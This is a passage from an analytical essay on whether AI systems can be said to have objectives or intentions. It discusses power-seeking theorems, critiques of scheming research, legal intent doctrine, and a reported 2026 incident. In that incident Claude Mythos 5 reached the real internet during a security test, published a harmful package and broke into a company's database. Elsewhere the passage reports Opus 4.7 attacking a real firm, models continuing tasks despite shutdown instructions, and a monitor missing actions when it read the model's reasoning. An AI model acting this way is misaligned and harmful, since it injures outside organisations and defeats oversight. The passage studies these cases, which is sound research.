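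This argument needs only an as-if model, because any system that behaves as an optimiser of $G_S$ would do the same harm. Sienicki and Sienicki limit it to systems that an objective-directed model usefully describes, and don't assume that every AI system has a stable objective. They note that harm also comes from misuse, unreliable execution and badly run organisations. For example, if the refund system pays fraudsters because it misreads account numbers, a better criterion won't prevent those payments.

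### From a fitted objective to a search for power

A system that can be modelled as a maximiser will not necessarily try to get money, computing power and freedom from interference. Some argue that any maximiser will, because these help with almost any objective. But a utility function can be fitted even to choices between kayaks and horses, and such choices alone are no cause for concern.

The best-known mathematical support comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which considers finite Markov decision processes where a decision-maker follows an optimal policy for a reward function over states. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors, one leading to a single room and the other to a hall with three rooms. Its reward depends only on the room where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four rooms, and in 18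 of them the best room is off the hall, so the optimal policy takes the second door for three quarters of the reward functions. The paper shows that, in environments with suitable symmetries, optimal policies tend to keep options open and to avoid being switched off, since a robot that is switched off can reach very few states.

The theorem applies to any optimal policy, however the robot arrives at it, so the robot doesn't need to want power or anything else. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond perfect optimisation to any decision-making that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, which would include soft-optimal policies.

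However, three quarters is a proportion of reward functions, and a fitted objective is only one function. If that function gives the highest value to the single room, the robot will go there and give up its other options. Developers also don't choose objectives at random. They may deliberately train a system to stop when someone tells it to, even if most reward functions would favour carrying on.

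The fitted objective must also apply to the new situation. A utility function over 500 described outcomes doesn't cover controlling a second computer if that isn't one of them. Researchers could extend the function in many ways, and a theorem about most extensions doesn't establish which one, if any, matches the system. A good fit to past choices also doesn't guarantee that the system will keep optimising the same thing. Even a perfect optimiser can be unpredictable in a new setting if nobody knows what it believes.

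Getting more resources can also make a system less likely to finish its task. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing with the computer it has, and a 95% chance with a second one. If finishing is all that counts, the criterion favours getting the second computer. If getting it takes so long that the chance falls to 85%, the criterion favours doing without. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that even when such an incentive exists, whether a trained system recognises and acts on it is a separate question. Turner and colleagues also show that greater power doesn't always make a move more likely to be optimal. They define power, roughly, as the reward a decision-maker could expect to get from a position, averaged over many reward functions. In one of their examples, a move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and its alternative to one with 2/3, yet the first move is less likely to be optimal.

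Researchers have fitted utilities to language models' preferences, but Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not write better essays to bring about outcomes they preferred. It would be odd to expect the same preferences to make them acquire resources.

The argument is stronger when it starts from training. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), learned policies will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. This condition is demanding, but developers try to meet it. Evidence of an intentional maximiser would also strengthen the argument. Such a system works out new actions when its circumstances change, as the noughts-and-crosses program that looks ahead did, so finding a represented objective that guided a system's plans would give researchers much better grounds for expecting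 it to pursue that objective by new means. Behaviour alone might not show that the system sought resources only as a means, since resources could look like a pseudo-terminal goal.

### Reading too much into behaviour

Some researchers report that language models already scheme, meaning that the models covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't share. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people thought she had invented the phrase, but nobody had worked out how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting him.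 Nim's best-known "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find similar faults in the research on scheming. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes models in mental terms that the results don't justify. In some experiments, a model receives instructions both to complete a set of problems and to shut down, and sometimes it continues with the problems. They point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without anyone calling it a threat to humanity. They advise researchers to speak of deception cautiously unless they can show that the model keeps an accurate picture of the facts while giving a false one.

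One reply is that talk of goals is often the only practical way to predict a complex system. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, call such talk a rational response to systems that adapt and persist, even if they have no minds. This supports as-if language, which Summerfield and colleagues accept is often hard to avoid, but it doesn't justify a researcher's move from "the model acted as if it wanted to avoid shutdown" to "the model wanted to avoid shutdown".

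They regard a model that does harm only by following instructions as much less worrying than one with malign goals of its own, because one can tell a fully compliant model what to do. A better reply is that a model can pursue one instruction so persistently that it stops responding to others, and something like this happened in 2026.

### An exercise that reached the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's computers. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Over nearly 1,900 actions, it tried to complete the exercise through the real internet. It published a harmful software package, which 15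 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database.

The model behaved as if it were maximising its chance of completing the exercise. This description fits how it persisted when one route failed, and the fact that Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the model had done. It also supports practical advice that doesn't depend on what the model believed, such as isolating test environments and blocking dangerous actions.

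One of Anthropic's monitoring systems illustrates the advantage of judging by conduct. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's reasoning, which kept describing the internet as simulated, but about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results.

The description doesn't cover what the model took itself to be doing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, attributed the attacks to the model's mistaken belief that the targets were part of the simulation. In September the company withdrew this explanation, saying it was too strong a claim to base on the model's own statements. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly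 recognised such evidence only three times.

Anthropic then edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from various points. Adding signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the harmful plan, raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, much as before. Telling the model outright that the site was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the plan 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time if three of the model's turns came in between.

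These results fit neither of the simplest explanations. A model that sincerely believed in the simulation and cared about real harm should have held back more often as its doubts grew, while one that wanted to finish at any cost should have ignored the flat statement as well. One could fit an objective that counts harm to outsiders only when the evidence is beyond doubt, but the same behaviour could come from self-serving reasoning or a tendency to continue whatever the model was already doing. Anthropic calls the behaviour biased reasoning and recklessness. Its tools for reading the model's internal states gave weak signs of unspoken doubt, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

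A claim about intention would also explain which belief or aim produced the conduct, and so what would change it. Better information should correct an honest mistake, but it would do little to change indifference to harm. The relevant belief can also differ between models. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack, 89% of the time it answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. More evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's site (69% of runs before and 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. Developers can act on this finding by stating clearly what a model may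 access, without deciding whether it truly believed it had permission.

### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never treated intent simply as a matter of what went on in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case from 1954, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended. American statutes already allow "electronic agents" to form contracts without any human review at the time.

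They conclude that a judge can ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular legal doctrine, and that whether the system "really" has intentions is the wrong question for a court. They treat legal status, meaning whether the system can have rights or be a party to a case, as a separate question. They would hold the people or companies behind a system responsible for what it does, and they don't propose to make AI systems legal persons.

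Suppose a car dealer's sales program agrees to sell a car for $9,000, and the buyer turns down another car as a result. A court could treat the program's acceptance as the dealer's, because the dealer chose to use the program and the buyer reasonably relied on it. The court would be treating the program as if it intended to sell the car, without taking a position on whether it has intentions.

Gervais and Nay support their case with an experiment in which an AI agent had to set up a working web service while they introduced faults such as missing software and file permission errors. In 50 trials, the agent usually changed its approach instead of repeating a failed step, and it never substituted a different objective, even when it gave up. Courts often treat this kind of persistence as a sign of purpose.

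The experiment shows that an AI agent can display the outward signs of intention. In people, those signs are evidence of intention because someone who persists usually wants the result. Without that link between persistence and wanting, each legal doctrine needs its own reason for accepting the signs as enough. In contract law, protecting a buyer who relied on an agreement is a good reason. A reason is harder to find in criminal law, where intent helps to determine how much blame someone deserves. For criminal law, Gervais and Nay favour the targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences.

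The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin see AI programs as agents that create risks but lack intentions. They note that the law can either ascribe intentions to such agents or hold someone to a standard of reasonable behaviour. The second approach avoids arguments about what the refund system was trying to do, because the question is whether the company took reasonable care. It is less useful when a legal rule depends on intent, as the rules on agreeing to a contract do.

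### When behaviour reveals intent

If a legal rule depends on intent, a test for intent would help. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives two definitions of intent, one based on an agent's beliefs and utilities and the other on its behaviour.

On their account, someone intends an outcome if they would have had no reason to act as they did had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Say the money is worth 10 to him and the garage 4, so the fire gains him 6. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would gain 10 by leaving the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain 6 from the fire and nothing from leaving the garage alone, so he did not intend to destroy the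 car.

For the subjective definition, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and $Y$ a set of outcomes. The agent intends $Y$ if, for some alternative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi\big]$$

and fixing any smaller set would not be enough. The expectations come from the agent's own model of the world, so a person who runs over a pedestrian without recognising him as the uncle he plans to kill does not intend to kill his uncle at that moment.

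Observers seldom have access to an AI system's model of the world, so to apply the behavioural definition they guarantee the outcome in the real environment and see whether the system changes its policy. Ward and colleagues apply this test to a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places did adapt.

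Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every possible change to the environment, and if it departs from an alternative only for strictly higher utility. They agree because, if an optimal agent switches to another policy once an outcome is guaranteed, that policy must then be at least as good, which is what the subjective definition requires. An agent that is not optimal may switch for some other reason.

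GPT-4, for example, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive.

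They argue that GPT-4 is close enough to robustly optimal for the behavioural definition to be useful, though they acknowledge it is unclear how far this holds for language models. The theorem covers only exact optimality, and a model whose choices depend on the order of the options isn't exactly optimal. They test GPT-4 by comparing what it does before and after an outcome is guaranteed, and even a thermostat could pass that test. If a stove is certain to keep the room at 65 degrees, the thermostat leaves the heating off. But a candle next to the thermostat can also keep the heating off while the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't robustly optimal, and the theorem gives no grounds for saying that it intended to warm the room.

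Both definitions also leave out intent based on knowledge, which many legal rules include. Under American tort law, a person can intend a harm by knowing with substantial certainty that it will follow, as Bob knew that Alice's car would burn. In the Mythos 5 incident, harming outside organisations would not in itself have completed the exercise, so the harm might not count as intended under either of Ward and colleagues' definitions. If a person had done the same things, a court applying the broader rule would have to establish whether they knew that the systems were real.
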